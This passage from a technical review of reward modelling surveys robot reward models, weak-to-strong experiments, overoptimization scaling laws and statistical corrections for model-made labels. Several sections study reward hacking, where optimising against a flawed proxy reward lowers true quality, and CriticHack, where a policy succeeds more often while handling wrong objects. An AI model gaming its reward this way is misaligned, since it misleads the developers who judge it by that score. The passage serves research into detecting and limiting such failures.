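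Yu and colleagues also tested learned rewards under less favorable conditions than DeepMind did. They trained each reward model once on a narrow set of labels, and people did not correct its mistakes in further rounds. More labels helped the reward model a great deal. With 20,000 expert steps instead of 10,000, the hopper in the second row of the main table reached 96.7 with learned rewards and 99.2 with zero rewards.

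The method probably has no direct counterpart for language assistants. An assistant doesn't need recordings to learn the effect of its next word, because the result is the existing text with that word added. In the running example, putting zeros in the empty cells of the factual accuracy column would train a reward model to treat 96,000 answers as inaccurate, so leaving those cells blank is the more cautious choice.

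### One reward model for many tasks

DeepMind's approach needed a new reward model and new sketches for every task. Since then, researchers have turned to general reward models that take a description of the task along with the video. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods. Many of them build on vision-language models (language models that also take images or video).

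SARM2 is a small example, with about 200 million parameters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, didn't use a full vision-language model but a frozen image encoder from one. Its predecessor, SARM, needed annotated stages for each task. SARM2 instead recognises 21 basic actions, such as pouring, that recur across tasks. This part learned from 66 hours of annotated video. A second part estimates how much of the task remains. At time t in a demonstration of length T, its label is

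$$r_t=-\frac{T-t}{T}$$

After 30 seconds of a two-minute demonstration, the label is −0.75. This labelling needs no human judgement, but the label also rises while the robot hesitates. To keep the model from just tracking elapsed time, the team added rewound frames to its input. People then annotated about 100 attempts by an early policy, and SARM2 labelled all new attempts by itself after that.

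On new demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, or typically about 14% of the task's length. Two general reward models built on vision-language models had errors four to six times as high on the five ordinary tasks, but they had not trained on these tasks, and the test measures agreement with elapsed time, not human judgment. The robot results are more convincing. Training with SARM2's rewards raised the success rate from 58% to 100% for folding shorts and from 50% to 90% for cleaning a whiteboard, though some of this gain is due to the training method.

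*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that NVIDIA uses to label up to 200,000 hours of video a day for its GR00T robot models. The reward model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model. It can grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5, label each half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure, or award points using a rubric the user writes. People following detailed guidelines supplied the half-second labels for training. The training data also include whole-attempt and rubric grades.

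### Agreement with human labels

On 2,831 attempts that people had graded from 1 to 5, FLORA's reward model was off by 0.40 of a grade on average. GPT-6 Astra was off by 0.55 and RoboReward, an earlier specialised model, by 0.67. FLORA's advantage came from partly completed tasks.

Finding the moment when something goes wrong is harder. On 40 two-armed recordings with human labels, FLORA caught 53.3% of the half-second steps labelled as failures. No general-purpose model caught more than 11.7%, and GPT-6 Astra caught none. But FLORA also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. At these rates, in 1,000 steps with 50 failures, it would flag about 27 of the failures and 105 normal steps. On 40 attempts that people had graded with a rubric, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate, with an average error of 0.036 against FLORA's 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

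NVIDIA built both of these smaller tests itself. If the annotators followed the same guidelines for the training and test labels, some of FLORA's lead on failures comes from having learned those guidelines.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues independently tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models, including FLORA's, on 1,117 videos of real robots whose policies made natural mistakes. Annotators had recorded which parts of the task were complete at each moment. FLORA's model was among the best at identifying the most complete attempt at a task, and was correct at least three quarters of the time. It was much less reliable at detecting lost progress, for instance when a robot knocked over a shelf it had just filled. It detected 47% of such losses, and only 17% of the losses it reported were real. None of the 27 models tracked lost progress reliably.

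The models also had no way to indicate that the images showed too little to judge. When no camera showed the task, most of the models that compared two frames still reported progress. A labeller like this assigns a label in every case, including those where it should leave the label blank.

### Shortcuts shared by the labeller and the judge

Some common tests can't detect these weaknesses. One measures how closely a reward model's score follows elapsed time in successful recordings, and FLORA's correlation on this test was 0.99 or higher. Elapsed time itself would score perfectly, so a reward model trained on time labels may do well because it has learned to track time.

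Liang and colleagues extend this warning to labels from vision-language models. These labels can reproduce the labelling model's shortcuts, so a related model may agree with the trained reward model only because they share a bias. Suppose the instruction is to put the cup in the left box, but the labelling model counts any neat placement as progress. The reward model learns to give credit for the right box too. A judge from the same family then gives it a high score, just as Rewards-in-Context scored well when evaluated by the models that had labelled its data.

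The survey's results suggest that a judge from a different family may not be enough. The general-purpose models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, detected dropped objects fairly well. But they detected misplaced objects barely better than chance, given how often they reported a loss overall. Models from all three companies could therefore approve the same wrong placement.

Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which optimising a robot's policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in errors. To test whether reward models catch such errors, the survey pairs a video of a correct attempt with one of a similar attempt that uses the wrong object or destination, and checks whether the correct one scores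 higher. On these videos, most of the models were worse at telling progress from loss than a rule that always answers "progress".

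## How well a reward model learns from another's labels: weak-to-strong experiments

Most of the cases so far lack a comparison with the same reward model trained on human labels for the same examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy reward models lose by training on pseudo-labels. Weak-to-strong experiments are designed to measure this loss. A small teacher labels the data, a larger student learns from those labels, and a second copy of the student learns from the original labels for comparison.

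Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. A developer with a scarce objective is in a similar position. In the running example, a reward model trained on 4,000 accuracy labels would probably be a weak teacher if used to label the other 96,000 responses.

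### The share of the gap recovered

The copy trained on the original labels is called the ceiling, because it shows what the student could have learned from good labels. With A for each model's accuracy on test pairs, the share of the gap that the student recovers is

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A_{student}-A_{teacher}}{A_{ceiling}-A_{teacher}}$$

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 1 billion parameters on part of HelpSteer3. The teacher chose the better answer in 74.03% of test pairs. A student with 8 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's labels, reached 75.74%, and the ceiling was 79.34%. The student recovered 1.71 of the 5.31 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 32%.

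A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0%, and one that matches the ceiling recovers 100%. The figure is negative if the student is worse than its teacher and exceeds 100% if the student beats the ceiling.

### OpenAI's results for reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training had taken very different amounts of computing, up to seven orders of magnitude apart. They tested three kinds of task, with plain training on the teacher's labels:

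| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | more than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's training data | usually about 10%, almost never more than 20% |

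Reward modelling did worst, and the team left the reason as an open question. Part of the problem was that students copied their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on human labels rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires human labels. Still, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

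The methods that helped on other tasks didn't help reward models. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data, improved the team's results on chess but not on reward modelling. On language tasks, they added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. When Le and colleagues later used this term with reward models, the students' average accuracy on familiar data fell slightly.

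Generative fine-tuning helped reward models most. Before training the student on the teacher's labels, the team trained it to write the conversations and answers in the preference data, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it brought recovery to 30–40%.

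Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can use weak labels better if the quality they describe is already prominent in its internal representations. Training on the answers could make their quality more prominent. The team also acknowledges a less favorable explanation, that the student may have picked up what good answers look like because some of the answers came from people or stronger models. This training needs no labels, so the developer in the running example could train on the text of all 100,000 responses before adding any pseudo-labels.

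### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must beat the teacher it imitates. Their theorem is about regression, where models predict a number. With y for the true score of an answer, t for the teacher's score and s for the student's:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(t-y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]$$

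The last term is the misfit, the average squared difference between the student's scores and the labels it trained on. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount.

The proof treats each way of scoring answers as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their scores. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. Suppose the truth is reachable, and so is every point on the straight line between any two reachable points. Then the lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, so the student would not have been at the nearest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

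In an example with three answers, the true score rises by one point for each correct claim. The student can only produce scores that lie on a straight line.

| Correct claims | True score | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The teacher's mean squared error is 0.24 and the misfit is 0.18. The student's error is exactly the difference, 0.06. A student learns whichever of its teacher's errors it can represent. This one copied the teacher's exaggeration of the gap between the worst and best answers, because a steeper line fits that well, but not the teacher's low score for the middle answer, because no straight line fits it.

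The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Training minimises squared error.
2. The set of scoring functions that the student can learn is convex, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set.
3. The true scoring function is in that set.
4. The student finds the best possible fit over all data, and not just over a sample.

A linear head on frozen features, like each of ArmoRM's, satisfies the second assumption, but fine-tuning a whole language model generally doesn't. The theorem also doesn't cover classification or the Bradley-Terry loss, which isn't squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to most of the reward models discussed here.

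Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms to the limit. One term is smaller when the student can approximate the truth more closely. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so cutting them to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many labels.

In experiments on artificial data and on the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. The two differed more in one set of results, for predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat. With all eight teachers, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, so the gain was smaller than the simple version of the theorem implies. The teacher with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit still produced the best student.

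When the better model taught the worse one instead, the student's misfit roughly equaled the accuracy it lost. A developer can measure misfit without human labels, but needs some to find out whether the teacher's labels that the student failed to reproduce were right or wrong.

### Six preference datasets and two kinds of test

Le and colleagues used three datasets on helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF) and three on harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF). For each dataset, they trained a teacher on half of the training pairs with the original labels, then trained a student on the other half with soft labels from the teacher. They did this with two model families, using Llama 3.2 1B as the teacher for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B as the teacher for Qwen3 8B, for a total of twelve combinations of dataset and family.

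They tested each student on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets for the same quality. UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4 rather than people, so the ceiling model for that dataset also learned from a model's labels.

Besides plain training, they tested a method of their own called ANCHOR. It discourages the student's internal states from moving far from where they started, on the theory that training on one narrow dataset overwrites general features that would be useful elsewhere. A frozen copy of the untrained student reads the same two answers, and the loss includes the distance between the two models' states:

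$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{soft}+\lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_1,y_2\}}\frac{1}{T_y d}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\big\|h_t(x,y)-h^{0}_t(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here h_t is the student's final-layer state at token t of the answer, h⁰_t is the frozen copy's state at the same token, T_y is the number of tokens in the answer, and d is the dimension of each state. The weight λ is 0.0001. In one typical run, training took 14% longer than without the extra term. The developer can discard the frozen copy after training.

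### Results on the student's own dataset

The table shows five of the twelve combinations, with accuracy in percent.

| Family and dataset | Teacher | Plain student | ANCHOR student | Ceiling | Recovered, plain | Recovered, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 77.60 | 79.34 | 32% | 67% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF harmless | 70.02 | 73.11 | 73.41 | 72.54 | 123% | 135% |
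| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 76.07 | 79.23 | −88% | 9% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.84 | 77.43 | −89% | 189% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 90.18 | 88.05 | 1,025% | 2,763% |

The percentages in the last two rows mean very little. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher and the ceiling are 0.08 points apart, which is one pair in a test set of 1,222. Dividing by that gap turns a gain of 0.82 points into a recovery of over 1,000%. On UltraFeedback, the −89% for plain training is a difference of about 7 pairs out of 1,728.

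Averaging the accuracies first and dividing afterwards is safer. Over all twelve combinations, the teachers averaged 2.2 points below the ceilings and the plain students 1.0 point below, so plain training recovered about 54% of the average gap. ANCHOR recovered slightly more than 100%. These figures are much higher than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found, but their students often had many orders of magnitude more compute than their teachers, while the students here had at most eight times as many parameters as theirs. The datasets also differ.

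Plain students beat their ceilings in five of the twelve combinations, so the ceiling isn't an upper limit. One possible reason is that the ceilings were trained on hard labels and the students on soft ones. A teacher may also smooth out disagreements among annotators, as SteerLM's attribute model seems to have done. Training a student on hard labels from the teacher would help separate these effects, but Le and colleagues didn't do this.

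### Results on unfamiliar datasets

A student might agree with its own dataset's annotators and still judge poorly elsewhere. On the two datasets that a student had not trained on, Le and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size trained on the test dataset's original labels. They then split the difference into two parts. Take the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on the helpful part of HH-RLHF:

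| 8B model | Accuracy on HH-RLHF helpful |
|---|---|
| Trained on HH-RLHF's original labels | 72.64 |
| Trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | 60.98 |
| Trained on the teacher's labels for HelpSteer3 | 54.42 |
| The same, with ANCHOR | 61.15 |

The plain student is 18.2 points behind the top model. Training on a different dataset accounts for 11.7 of those points, which would remain even with perfect copies of HelpSteer3's labels. The teacher's labels account for the other 6.6.

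This is an extreme case. The next table gives averages over all 24 combinations of family, training dataset and unfamiliar test. It includes SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes reasons based on principles and the teacher then picks the label.

| Method | Total gap in points | Gap with original labels | Added by the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
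| Confidence term | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

With plain training, about four-fifths of the gap would have remained even with the original labels. More varied data would therefore probably help a reward model work on new kinds of answers more than a better teacher would.

Some of the 5.22 points may reflect differences between the datasets rather than errors. Their labellers valued different things and saw different answers. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. A reward model that faithfully learned one group's preferences should sometimes disagree with another group. Le and colleagues note that their tests can't separate these causes.

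Plain students beat their teachers on 22 of the 24 unfamiliar tests. Their average lead across all 24 was 2.4 points, twice their average lead on familiar data. They scored lower than models trained on the test dataset, but their teachers fell further short. These results are more encouraging than the paper suggests when it presents them as a warning that gains on familiar data can hide failures elsewhere.

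### How much of the gain is due to ANCHOR

ANCHOR reduced the performance drop from using the teacher's labels by about 0.9 points on average, and Le and colleagues tested whether simpler restraints would do the same. The table shows by how many points the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
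| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the parameters | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Both simpler methods produced part of the gain, and the penalty on parameter changes did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. This fits what Burns and colleagues saw in students that trained for too long. Any method that keeps the student from fitting its teacher's labels too closely seems to help somewhat.

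The table probably overstates ANCHOR's performance, because the team chose λ on HelpSteer3 before using it everywhere else. They tried only three values, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might do better. ANCHOR also failed in one case, where the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, below the plain student's 59.39% and the teacher's 59.43%. The model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 58.40% there, so most of the difficulty came from the data.

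### Optimising against a gold reward model

These results all measure accuracy on answers that somebody else chose. Once an assistant trains on a reward model's scores, reward hacking can make this accuracy a poor guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a reward model trained on another reward model's labels.

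They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to give hard labels to 100,000 pairs of answers, and kept 10% of the pairs as a test set. On the rest, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against one of these proxies and tracked the assistant's score on both the proxy and the gold model. Zhang and colleagues used a similar set-up to test SMORM.

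To measure how far optimisation had changed the assistant, the team used the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n selection, this is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{best\text{-}of\text{-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how fast true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. In best-of-n selection, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

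Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. True reward then peaks at d = 2, where it is 1.0 above its starting value. This corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and reduces the gain in true reward to 0.75. The proxy's score is higher at d = 3, so a developer who watched only the proxy would choose the worse setting.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so true reward peaked at a larger n and reached a higher maximum.

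### Which errors make true reward fall

The team's analysis separates two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise unrelated to the answer. If both follow bell curves and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward 1.6 points above average. Selecting harder therefore keeps raising the true reward, but by less than the proxy suggests.

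Answer quality falls only if the proxy reward model's errors grow as the assistant moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the assistant then writes ever longer answers, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be the main reason for the decline. This makes systematic errors in a teacher's pseudo-labels more dangerous than random ones.

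Fresh labels can postpone the decline. If the developer retrains the proxy k times on fresh labels for the current assistant's answers, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of βd log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the team didn't test it. It supports the suggestion by Bai and colleagues to keep labelling new answers during training.

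The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original assistant, brought no such benefit. It affected true reward the same way as stopping training earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

The gold model is the teacher in these experiments, so they measure how much is lost between a teacher and its student. Like the SMORM tests, they leave out what is lost between the gold model and people. Human approval could therefore peak earlier than the gold score with pseudo-labels.

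### What more labels buy

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and less reward hacking. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times changed nothing. The 4,000 labels in the running example are only about twice this minimum, although today's base models may need fewer.

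Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

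The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the assistant can do no better than pick the best relevant one. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best answer improves very slowly as the number of answers grows. The best of 1,000 random draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The formula also suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that optimising further adds only the risk of reward hacking.

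To test this, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached in best-of-n selection, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than which formula describes it.

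If the peak is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 4,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the peak by about 18%, and increasing it to 200,000 adds another 3%. A developer who fills in 96,000 missing labels can therefore expect a gain of about 18% at best, because the calculation assumes that the new labels are as good as the old ones.

The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues decided close comparisons at random, which reversed a third of the labels. This is encouraging for pseudo-labels with random errors, but not for those with systematic ones. The theory also assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, whereas real reward models learn by generalising between similar answers.

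The team didn't use human preferences or train an assistant. Every answer in their tests came from the original model, so they never tried the proxies on the unusual answers that reinforcement learning can produce.

The problem also appears in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that train the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to Aouad and colleagues, performance with these methods also rises and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a gold model to test combinations of several reward models as a defence. It notes that developers can't always avoid the problem by using larger proxies, because these usually have to start from extensively pretrained language models.

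### Weak-to-strong students under optimisation

Burns and colleagues asked whether a student that recovers most of the gap would also hold up when an assistant is trained against it, but left the question for later work. Le and colleagues took a small step toward answering it. They had their Llama reward models pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts and counted how often the choice matched the original labels, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

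| Student's training dataset | Plain training | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 55.5% |

ANCHOR's accuracy advantage thus carries over to mild selection. But choosing the best of four answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.64, while Gao and colleagues went up to about 10 in their best-of-n tests. A student's remaining errors could matter far more at that divergence, particularly those it shares with its teacher.

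## Correcting model-made labels with a small human sample

Errors that a student shares with its teacher are hard to find because the training labels contain the same errors. A developer can find them by having people label a few hundred of the answers the teacher labeled. An existing statistical method uses such a sample to correct a much larger set of model-made labels, and in February 2026 two teams built it into their training losses.

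### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a labelling model reproduces their verdicts but reverses them at random with rate r. The labels then favour A with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-r)\,p+r\,(1-p)=(1-2r)\,p+r$$

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.2, this gives 0.62. A reward model trained on many such labels would still rank A first, but would put the two scores 0.49 apart instead of 0.85. Because of the errors, the developer needs about three times as many labels to detect the preference with the same certainty.

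A consistent bias in the labels can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose A is short and accurate, B is long and vague, and the labelling model is biased toward long answers. People choose A 70% of the time, but the labelling model chooses it only 40% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns to rank B first, and a hundred times as many labels would only make that result more certain.

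If the developer knows the rate of random reversals, a change to the loss can undo them on average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{corrected}=\frac{(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{given label})-r\,\mathcal{L}(\text{opposite label})}{1-2r}$$

When r is 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the given label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. *CleanRM* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to reward models. It allows error rates to differ between the two kinds of mistake and from answer to answer, and estimates them with the help of a few clean labels. If the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Rates that vary can in principle also describe a bias, such as a labeller that errs mostly on long answers, but a few clean labels may not be enough to estimate them well.

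### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a correction that needs no assumptions about how the model errs. For example, a developer might want to know what share of an assistant's responses are safe. A model labels 10,000 responses, 80% of them as safe. People and the model both label another 500, drawn at random from the same source. The model labels 78% of these as safe, while people label 70% as safe.

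The model is therefore about 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate for the assistant is 80 − 8 = 72%. With f for the model's label and y for the human one, the general formula is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)$$

The first sum runs over the N responses that only the model labelled, and the second over the n that people labelled as well.

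The developer could also ignore the model and use the 70% from the human labels. The corrected figure is more precise because people and the model usually agree. Suppose they disagree on 16% of the 500 responses. The human-minus-model difference is then −1 for 60 responses, +1 for 20 and 0 for the other 420, and its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The variance of the human labels themselves is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard errors are

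$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.154}{500}}\approx 0.018 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{500}}\approx 0.0205$$

The developer would need about 650 human labels to reach a standard error of 0.018 without the model, so the model's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 150 more human ones. Another million model labels would raise the equivalent total only to about 680, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels. Without the correction, the model's estimate of 80% would have a standard error of 0.004, so it would look very precise despite being wrong.

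The gain depends on how often the model agrees with people. If they disagreed on 5% of responses and the average gap were 3 points, the 500 human labels would be as informative as about 1,800 used alone. If they disagreed on 30%, with the gap still at 8 points, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by using the data to choose a weight for the model's labels, from 0, which ignores them, to 1, which gives the original formula. Its theory and experiments indicate that the result is essentially never worse than with either of those two weights. In the safety example, the best weight is about 0.63, which makes the 500 human labels as informative as about 760 used alone.

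*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must also be independent of the human labels used to correct them. Suppose the developer in the running example trains an accuracy model on the 4,000 human labels and then measures its errors on the same labels. The model has partly memorised them, so its errors look smaller than they are, and the correction is too small.

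Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every human label both to train the labeling models and to correct their errors. They divide the human labels into, for example, ten groups and train ten models, each on nine of the groups. They then compare each model's labels with the human labels only on the group it has not seen, and average the ten models' labels on the large set. They used this method to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, from satellite images and as few as 319 plots of land with reliable labels from field visits. The resulting ranges were narrower than those from the reliable labels alone or from reserving some of those labels for training. Training ten models takes little compute with the decision trees they used, but a lot with large reward models.

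### Correcting the loss

A training loss is an average over examples, so a developer can correct it in the same way as the share of safe responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses how much more probable the assistant π makes an answer than the original model π_ref did:

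$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss on these scores then trains the assistant directly. Let ℓ(z) be this loss for a pair with the human verdict z, and ℓ(ẑ) the loss with the labelling model's verdict. The debiased loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{large}\ell(\hat z_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{small} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

When people and the labelling model agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, the correction subtracts the loss for the model's label and adds the loss for the human label. The difference between these losses equals the difference between the pair's two scores, so every disagreement pushes the scores toward the human label equally strongly, however far apart the scores already are.

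The weights w_i matter when the human-labelled answers come from a different source, such as an older public dataset. Each weight is a density ratio:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{AI}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{Hum}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{AI}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{Hum}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the large set of answers, and π_Hum is the source of the human-labelled ones. If π_AI is three times as likely as π_Hum to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. Pairs that resemble the large set therefore dominate the correction. The ratios can become extreme for long texts. If every token of an answer is 10% more probable under π_AI, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens, and one such pair could outweigh all the others. Xia and colleagues' theory assumes that this doesn't happen.

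They also derive a limit on how far the trained assistant falls short of the best possible one. The part of this limit due to the small human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which people and the labelling model disagree and n is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 16% to 4% therefore halves this part, as does quadrupling the number of human labels.

### How well the corrected loss worked

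In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the correct ones. They then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each assistant won. For film reviews, a classifier compared the assistant's text with the original model's and chose the more positive one. For the other tasks, a language model compared the assistant's answers with reference answers.

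| Task | Original model | All labels treated alike | Corrected loss | Every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, labels from a small language model | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The first three rows show tests of the method on random errors, though Xia and colleagues designed it for systematic ones. The last row is more realistic. Qwen3-1.7B supplied the labels to be corrected, and the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for the human labelers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction closed 60% of the gap between the two kinds of training, compared with 92% for dialogue with random reversals. Qwen3-30B also judged the result, so the experiment measures agreement with that model, not with people.

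None of these comparisons includes an assistant trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. The corrected loss might therefore do better mainly because it gives those labels more influence, while the other labels contribute little. A second set of experiments gives some support to this explanation. In it, Xia and colleagues corrected IPO, a related method that maximises the estimated chance that people will prefer the assistant's answers to the original model's. With labels from two language models that agreed on 78% of pairs, the correction raised the win rate for summaries from 77.6% to 79.0%. Adding a term based only on the high-quality labels raised it further, to 82.4%.

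The DPO experiments also do not test the density-ratio weights, because both sets of pairs came from the same source, so the true weights were all 1.

### DeDPO and image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, used nearly the same loss to train image generators, and they did include a comparison with human labels alone. They chose the human-labelled pairs at random from the full dataset, so they needed no density ratios:

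$$\mathcal{L}_{DeDPO}=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{all}\ell(\hat z_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{small}\big[\ell(z_i)-\ell(\hat z_i)\big]$$

They show that this amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. Pairs without a human label keep the model's label ẑ. Pairs with one get the target

$$t=\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

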